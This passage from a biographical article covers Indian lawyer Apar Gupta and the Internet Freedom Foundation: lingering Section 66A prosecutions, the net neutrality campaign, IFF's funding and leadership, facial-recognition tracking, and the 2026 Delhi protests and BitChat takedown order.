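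If ignorance had been the main cause, the order should have ended most of the new cases, but it did not. Either the copies never reached police stations, or officers received them and carried on. Sekhri and Gupta had set aside the possibility of deliberate defiance, which deserved more attention. Gupta's *Section 66A returns to its grave after accidental resurrection* (2019) describes how even a Delhi High Court judgment, in a case about Netflix, included the offence by mistake, apparently as the court recorded a ministry's arguments.

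IFF's Zombie Tracker, a public database of cases that include a Section 66A charge, was an attempt to find out how many remained. CivicDataLab's *Stop 66A*, which holds the tracker's code, links to the 2018 study as background. A later, widely circulated figure of 745 cases pending in the district courts of 11 states appears to come from the tracker. IAS Score's *No more prosecutions under Section 66A of IT Act* (2022), a digest for civil service candidates, repeats it. District courts were the main gap in the 2018 searches, which is probably why the later number is so much larger.

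PUCL went back to the Supreme Court in 2021, and in July the judges called the continuing prosecutions "shocking". The remark was about police conduct, although some accounts of Gupta's career make it sound like a comment on the study. India Legal reported that Justice Nariman, who had written the 2015 judgment, expressed surprise. The Court asked the government to respond within two weeks, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *PUCL approaches Supreme Court seeking directions against continued prosecutions*. It did not close any cases at that stage.

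On 12 October 2022, the Supreme Court of India explicitly ordered an end to the remaining Section 66A prosecutions, declaring the charge deleted from every pending case. The 2019 order had only circulated a judgment and left others to act on it. Defendants now no longer had to find a lawyer who would spot the error. The 2022 order also requires any publication that quotes Section 66A, public or private, to tell readers that the Court has struck it down. In 2018, Sekhri and Gupta had complained that commercial publishers, including LexisNexis, reprinted the section with only a footnote. The requirement also covers any future edition of Gupta's own commentary that quotes the section.

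The Court's 2022 order let prosecutors continue with any other offence charged alongside Section 66A. Sekhri and Gupta had found that almost every Section 66A case included one, so for most defendants the order removed a charge without ending the prosecution. Sekhri and Gupta had also noticed rising use of Section 66 and of Section 67, which covers online obscenity, and wondered whether police were using them as substitutes for Section 66A. They did not have the data to answer this, and the order does not address it.

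### Columns, interviews and lectures

Gupta told SCC Online that they contribute to public debate by being able to explain clearly what a legal proposal would do. They had recently had little time for peer-reviewed journals. Most of their public writing has been in newspapers and on news sites, where they have repeatedly argued that the state takes new powers over the internet before building safeguards.

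Scroll's *Stories written by Apar Gupta* lists a column comparing new Indian rules on monitoring online content with China's model of surveillance. The case for such rules is that disinformation spreads quickly online and the authorities need ways to counter it. Gupta argued in response that India could fight disinformation only after it had passed a comprehensive privacy law. Such a law can limit the profiling that campaigns use to aim false stories at particular people, but it does little about rumours that relatives forward to one another.

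In another Scroll column, about a 2017 ruling on linking Aadhaar to tax numbers, Gupta expressed "cautious optimism" because the Supreme Court had said the whole identity scheme must still pass a strict privacy test. The scheme passed most of that test in September 2018. Two days later, the Indian Express published Gupta's column on the result, "Message from a verdict". Gupta had been one of the challengers' lawyers, so these columns give a participant's view of the case.

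Gupta also argues that officials keep extending old methods of media control to new technology. In a third Scroll column, he wrote that the "licence raj", India's former system of requiring government permits for much of business, survived as a means of controlling the media. He returned to the theme in "Old censorship on a new medium", published in The Hindu on 27 November 2023, about a draft broadcasting law that would have applied rules designed for television to streaming services and online news. The government wanted a single modern law to replace its 1995 cable television statute, and viewers do now watch the same programmes through several technologies. It withdrew a revised draft in 2024 after many publishers and creators objected, so Gupta can claim only part of the credit.

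In interviews, Gupta still draws the distinction between offensive and illegal speech that decided the Section 66A case. Speaking to The Wire about police surveillance of a protest in Delhi, Gupta said that a video abusing the prime minister might offend people but "that by itself does not make it illegal". They also objected to the secrecy of the takedowns. In an interview with The Quint soon after X lost the Sahyog case, Gupta discussed how censorship changes people's behaviour online, along with the security and privacy concerns about moving government email to Zoho, an Indian software company.

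Besides the seminars at National Law Universities, Gupta has given the Krishna Raj Memorial Lecture, named after a long-serving editor of the Economic and Political Weekly. Reuters Institute's *Internet freedom and independent press in 2023* (2023) records Gupta's online talk on 8 November 2023 about press freedom in India. Gupta also started a YouTube channel on digital policy called "1984", and told BW Legal World that they regularly reread George Orwell, among other writers. In January 2026 Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, named Gupta one of its fellows for the year.

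## Co-founding and leading the Internet Freedom Foundation

Gupta became a campaigner and an independent advocate at about the same time. In March 2015, three days after the Section 66A judgment, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) opened a consultation on whether phone companies could treat some online services differently from others. The campaign against allowing this grew into IFF.

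### The SaveTheInternet.in campaign

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or favour particular online services, or charge different prices for them. Without it, a phone company could charge extra for internet calls that compete with its own, or let customers watch one video site for free while a rival site used up their data. The phone companies complained that apps such as WhatsApp were taking their calling and messaging revenue without paying for licences or networks.

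Gupta and other volunteers set up SaveTheInternet.in, which helped people email answers to TRAI's technical questions. Ashoka says over a million people took part, while Gupta said in Bar & Bench's *Apar Gupta wins Ashoka Fellowship for work with Internet Freedom Foundation* that close to a million had petitioned the regulator. In February 2016 TRAI banned phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on what the customer looked at.

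The ban ended Free Basics in India. Under this scheme, Facebook gave people free access to selected websites through a partner phone company. Facebook argued that someone who could not afford a data plan was better off with a few free sites than with none. The campaigners replied that a company would decide which part of the internet poor people saw, and that new Indian websites would struggle against free competitors. The Reuters Institute credits the campaign with stopping the introduction of Free Basics, though one Indian network was already offering it.

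The 2016 rule covered only prices. TRAI recommended wider net neutrality rules in November 2017, and the government wrote them into the phone companies' licences in October 2018.

Eight of the campaigners launched IFF as a permanent organisation on 15 August 2016, India's Independence Day: Gupta, Aravind Sulekha, Karthik Balakrishnan, Rachita Taneja, Raman Chima, Rohin Dharmakumar, Kiran Jonnalagadda and Nikhil Pahwa. It had no staff until April 2018.

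### How IFF works

IFF usually starts by explaining an issue to the public and gathering support, then takes it to a regulator, parliament or court. Ashoka describes Gupta recruiting supporters through college seminars, Reddit discussions and visits to technology companies, often with satire and short videos. Petitions help IFF show officials that others share its concerns.

On 12 November 2018, TRAI opened its next consultation, asking whether it should regulate messaging and calling apps as it does phone services. Three days later, Gupta (2018) published a five-page public summary of the roughly 42-page paper, *Our Summary of the OTT Consultation Paper*. In January 2019, he signed the Internet Freedom Foundation's formal reply, *IFF's Submission on TRAI's Consultation Paper on OTT*, which answered the regulator question by question.

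IFF has also drafted laws. After the Supreme Court upheld criminal defamation in 2016, IFF supported SpeechBill.in, a campaign to repeal the offence and put the civil law of defamation into a single statute. Ashoka reports that more than 4,000 people and organisations signed in support. Tathagata Satpathy, a member of parliament, introduced the resulting bill in 2017.

The SaveOurPrivacy campaign followed in 2018. Thirty-five groups, including IFF, published a model data protection law that also limited state surveillance. Two members of parliament, Shashi Tharoor and D. Ravikumar, introduced versions of it. Gupta told Bar & Bench that IFF had drafted three bills by early 2020, probably these two and the defamation bill.

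None of the three bills became law, and Parliament has not passed a bill from a member who is not a minister since 1970. Such bills can still put a detailed alternative on the record, and the privacy campaign gave IFF a text to compare with the government's drafts. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but IFF objected to its broad exemptions for the state.

IFF gets much of the evidence for this work from requests under the Right to Information Act, 2005, which it uses to find out what the government is buying, blocking or planning. If IFF thinks an official has acted unlawfully, it often sends a legal notice, a formal letter of complaint that may come before a lawsuit. In 2022 Indian internet providers were blocking the website of VLC, a free media player, and nobody had told its developers why. IFF helped the developers send a notice demanding the blocking order and a hearing, and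 the government lifted the block that November.

IFF's own lawsuits have produced less. In 2019 it asked the Gujarat High Court to overturn local bans on the video game PUBG, under which police had arrested students for playing, but the court refused to take up the case. That year it also petitioned the Supreme Court to require judicial oversight of phone and internet interception, and the petition has been pending for about seven years. A legal notice costs little and can succeed when an official has no good reason to defend a decision, as with VLC, but the government has much more reason to resist a change to its surveillance powers.

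### Indian money only

Gupta chose early on to run IFF without foreign funding. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, Indian organisations need Home Ministry approval to accept money from abroad, and the Act restricts political activity by those that do. Ashoka argues that this has pushed most Indian digital rights groups towards research and away from campaigning and lawsuits. IFF also had reason to avoid needing the Home Ministry's approval, because it regularly opposes the ministry, which orders electronic surveillance and runs the Sahyog Portal.

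Ashoka goes too far in claiming that domestic funding leaves "no limitation" on how IFF can engage with parliament, regulators and courts. Indian companies and philanthropists also have reasons to avoid annoying the government, so a group that depended on a few of them could face similar pressure. Many small donors would give better protection, but IFF was slow to find them. In 2019 Ashoka counted just over 110 members and 1,500 donations. By early 2020 IFF had about 127 members who paid monthly.

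So few members probably could not have paid for a staff of lawyers and campaigners. Gupta told Bar & Bench that one-time and organisational donors also kept IFF financially stable. Members received quarterly calls with the leadership, which IFF also posted on YouTube, and monthly accounts of income and spending.

IFF still publishes monthly reports. *Defending the digital republic*, its call for new trustees, describes it as "funded by thousands of Indians". According to IFF's supporters, most of its money now comes from small, repeated donations, supplemented by grants and gifts from companies and philanthropies. The number of donors alone does not show how well IFF could manage without the larger gifts.

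### Project Panoptic and the Masood case

Facial recognition software compares a photograph or video frame with stored images of known faces. Police can use it to look for a suspect or a missing child in a crowd, but they must scan everyone else there too. Indian police forces and other public bodies began buying these systems before the country had a data protection law, and often announced them only in tender documents.

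IFF built Project Panoptic to track them. Volunteers from DataKind, a group that does data work for charities, and Frappe, an Indian software company, helped build the public database. Many of its entries come from information requests. By November 2021 it covered 78 projects with combined budgets of about 9.6 billion rupees, or roughly $130 million at the time. By 2024 it listed more than 120 government tenders. One project can involve several tenders, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

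Journalists at WIRED, Al Jazeera and the Times of India have used the database, including for stories about how weak a match some police systems accept. IFF has also used it to support a case in Hyderabad, a city with about 600,000 surveillance cameras.

During the pandemic, police there stopped S. Q. Masood, a local activist, in the street, had Masood take off a face mask, and took a photograph without Masood's consent. Masood sent the police a legal notice with IFF's help, then filed a public interest case in the Telangana High Court. In the petition, which IFF helped draft, Masood argues that no law authorises the city's use of facial recognition, that the police have not shown it to be necessary or proportionate, and that there are no safeguards against misuse.

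These arguments follow the test the Supreme Court set out in its 2017 privacy ruling. The first is probably the strongest, because the state must point to a law before a court needs to consider how useful the cameras are. In January 2022 the High Court asked the state government and the police to respond. The case still appears to be pending, and the police have been able to keep using the technology.

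### Changes of leadership

Gupta began as a trustee. Pranav M B (2019) wrote in *What is IFF?*, the notice for a talk in Bangalore, that IFF appointed Gupta as its first executive director towards the end of 2018. IFF published a post about its future plans in late September of that year, and Gupta dates most of their work there from October.

Gupta still held the post in August 2021, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Internet Freedom Foundation Joins GNI's Civil Society Constituency* (2021). The network brings together technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors to work on free expression and privacy.

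The date Gupta left is less certain. Profiles and other accounts give dates from March to November 2023. Some accounts that say July and some that say November rely on the same IFF post, "Transitions and achieving our true potential", dated 18 July. IFF may therefore have announced the change in July and completed it in November.

Gupta's titles fit this explanation. On 8 November 2023, the Reuters Institute still called Gupta IFF's "founder and director". Five weeks later, *The Internet* (2023), a Centre for Communication Governance podcast episode about net neutrality, described Gupta as having "previously served as the Executive Director and later Founder Director". Gupta may therefore have stepped down as Executive Director in mid-2023 and spent a few months as Founder Director before leaving. This does not explain the March and April dates.

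Prateek Waghre took over as executive director. Ars Electronica's *Internet Freedom Foundation* listed Waghre as IFF's policy director in 2022. According to Tech Policy Press' *Prateek Waghre*, Waghre is a technologist who spent nearly a decade in the industry, working on the networks that deliver web content, before moving into policy research. It is unclear exactly when Gupta left the role or when Waghre started.

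IFF thanked Waghre in a farewell post on 2 November 2024, and Gupta returned that month as Founder Director. Some later biographies leave out the gap. Tech Policy Press's, for example, states that Gupta has led IFF since 2018.

In the 2020 interview with Bar & Bench, Gupta said that social change often needs "sustainable organisations that outlast the interest or capacity of a single person". IFF carried on without Gupta for about a year, but Gupta then returned to run it. Its later search for trustees, its first attempt to expand its board, could make it less dependent on its founders.

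### Meta's shareholders and the Sanchar Saathi app

On 31 May 2023, Gupta presented a shareholder proposal at the annual meeting of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The proposal was for a report on allegations of political entanglements and biased content moderation by the company in India. Meta's board recommended voting against it, saying the company's existing policies and human rights work made another report unnecessary. About 5% of the votes supported the proposal.

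That result understates the proposal's support among Meta's other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes through a special class of shares, so no proposal can pass without his support. If he voted with the board, more than a tenth of the remaining votes went to the proposal. Most other shareholders still rejected it, and Meta did not have to produce the report.

A campaign against a government app went better. In late 2025 the telecoms department ordered phone makers to install Sanchar Saathi, an app for blocking stolen phones and reporting fraud, on every new phone sold in India. The government said the order would protect customers. Gupta and IFF objected to the state putting its own software on everyone's phone without asking. The government dropped the requirement within days.

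Opposition politicians had also attacked the order, and Apple was reportedly unwilling to comply, so IFF was only one source of the pressure. In April 2026 the government dropped a similar proposal to require an Aadhaar app on smartphones after further objections.

Gupta and IFF have both received awards for this kind of work. Ashoka elected Gupta a fellow in 2019. Existing or former fellows nominate candidates, and some of those chosen receive a personal stipend for three years. Gupta told Bar & Bench that the main benefits were the network and the training, and that the stipend did not replace an organisation's own funding. In February 2025 IFF won the Privacy and Human Rights Award of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection regulators. Waghre deserves some of the credit, having led IFF for most of the previous year.

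### The July 2026 protests

In May 2026, young Indians started the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement, after the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *From the internet to the streets* (2026), the party's first campaign was about leaked questions from NEET, the national entrance exam for medical colleges. By July, students were gathering at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site.

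The authorities cut internet access in parts of central Delhi on 20 July, the day of a planned march on parliament. SFLC.in's *Internet Shutdowns Should Not Become a Tool to Restrict Peaceful Protest* (2026) criticised the shutdown the same day. Gupta told Open that IFF had counted at least five orders suspending mobile internet around the site since mid-July, and that there were also reports of signal jammers.

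IFF posted a safety guide for protesters. By Gupta's account, it explained their constitutional rights, advised them to go with friends and carry water, and covered digital safety during surveillance and shutdowns. Open's interviewer said that Gupta had advised protesters to use BitChat, the Bluetooth messaging app. Gupta replied that they had not advised anyone to break the law, and that such an app could help a student find a friend after a police baton charge or reach an ambulance.

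Republic TV, a news channel whose best-known presenter is Arnab Goswami, treated the guide as something more sinister. Gupta says someone from the channel phoned on the afternoon of 24 July and passed the call to an editor called Niranjan, who kept interrupting and calling the guide a "dossier". The channel then posted an edited recording on YouTube, presenting it as Goswami interrogating Gupta. Gupta says Goswami was never on the line and nobody had told them about the recording. They sent the channel a pocket Oxford English Dictionary.

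This is Gupta's account, and Gupta has an obvious interest in the dispute. The full recording would show who was speaking and what the channel cut. The guide's contents are easier to judge, and such advice was not unusual. SFLC.in also published resources for protesters on communicating offline and getting legal help, and its free helpline received more than 500 requests during the period.

At 11:16 pm on 23 July, the night before the phone call, the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre sent GitHub the three-hour notice to remove BitChat's code. The notice covered the main project, the Android version and the page for downloading Android releases, according to *India Orders GitHub to Take Down Jack Dorsey's Bitchat Amid Protests* (2026). The public learned of the notice because Dorsey, the app's creator and a co-founder of Twitter, posted it online.

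BitChat needs no account, phone number or central server. Officials wrote in the notice that this "significantly impedes lawful interception, attribution, and investigation", and warned that people could exploit the app during riots, terrorism or internet shutdowns. Prokerala's *Govt directs GitHub to remove Bitchat repositories citing security concerns* (2026) reported that officials also cited intelligence about the use of such apps to organise unlawful assemblies and violent protests.

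The concern about investigations is real, because police can usually ask a messaging company for account records and BitChat has no company server that would hold them. But the lack of a server also makes the app useful to people with lawful reasons to communicate during a shutdown. In their reported reasons, the officials cited what someone might do with the app and did not identify an unlawful message.

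Besides objecting to the use of Section 79(3)(b) as a blocking power, Gupta argued that the cybercrime centre had no legal authority to direct censorship. He compared deleting the code to seizing a printing press, and said that it would stop security researchers from checking the app for flaws. He also called the order futile, because programmers can easily copy code from GitHub and post it elsewhere. But if copies are that easy to make, the order does less harm to protesters and researchers than seizing a printing press would, even though it is also a poor way to stop protesters using BitChat. The stronger objection is that the order could set a precedent for similar notices about other private messaging tools, whose developers might give in more easily.

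The dispute over surveillance continued after the protests. On 29 July, SFLC.in (2026) responded to reports that the authorities had used technology to monitor everyone around Jantar Mantar. The Wire described drones, surveillance vans and videographers, and AI systems that processed the material they collected. It also reported that police were opening cases and arresting protesters. Gupta argued in The Wire that the police had no legal authority for this surveillance. Masood's case in Hyderabad raises the same objection to facial recognition, so a ruling in Masood's favour could help protesters in Delhi challenge its use.
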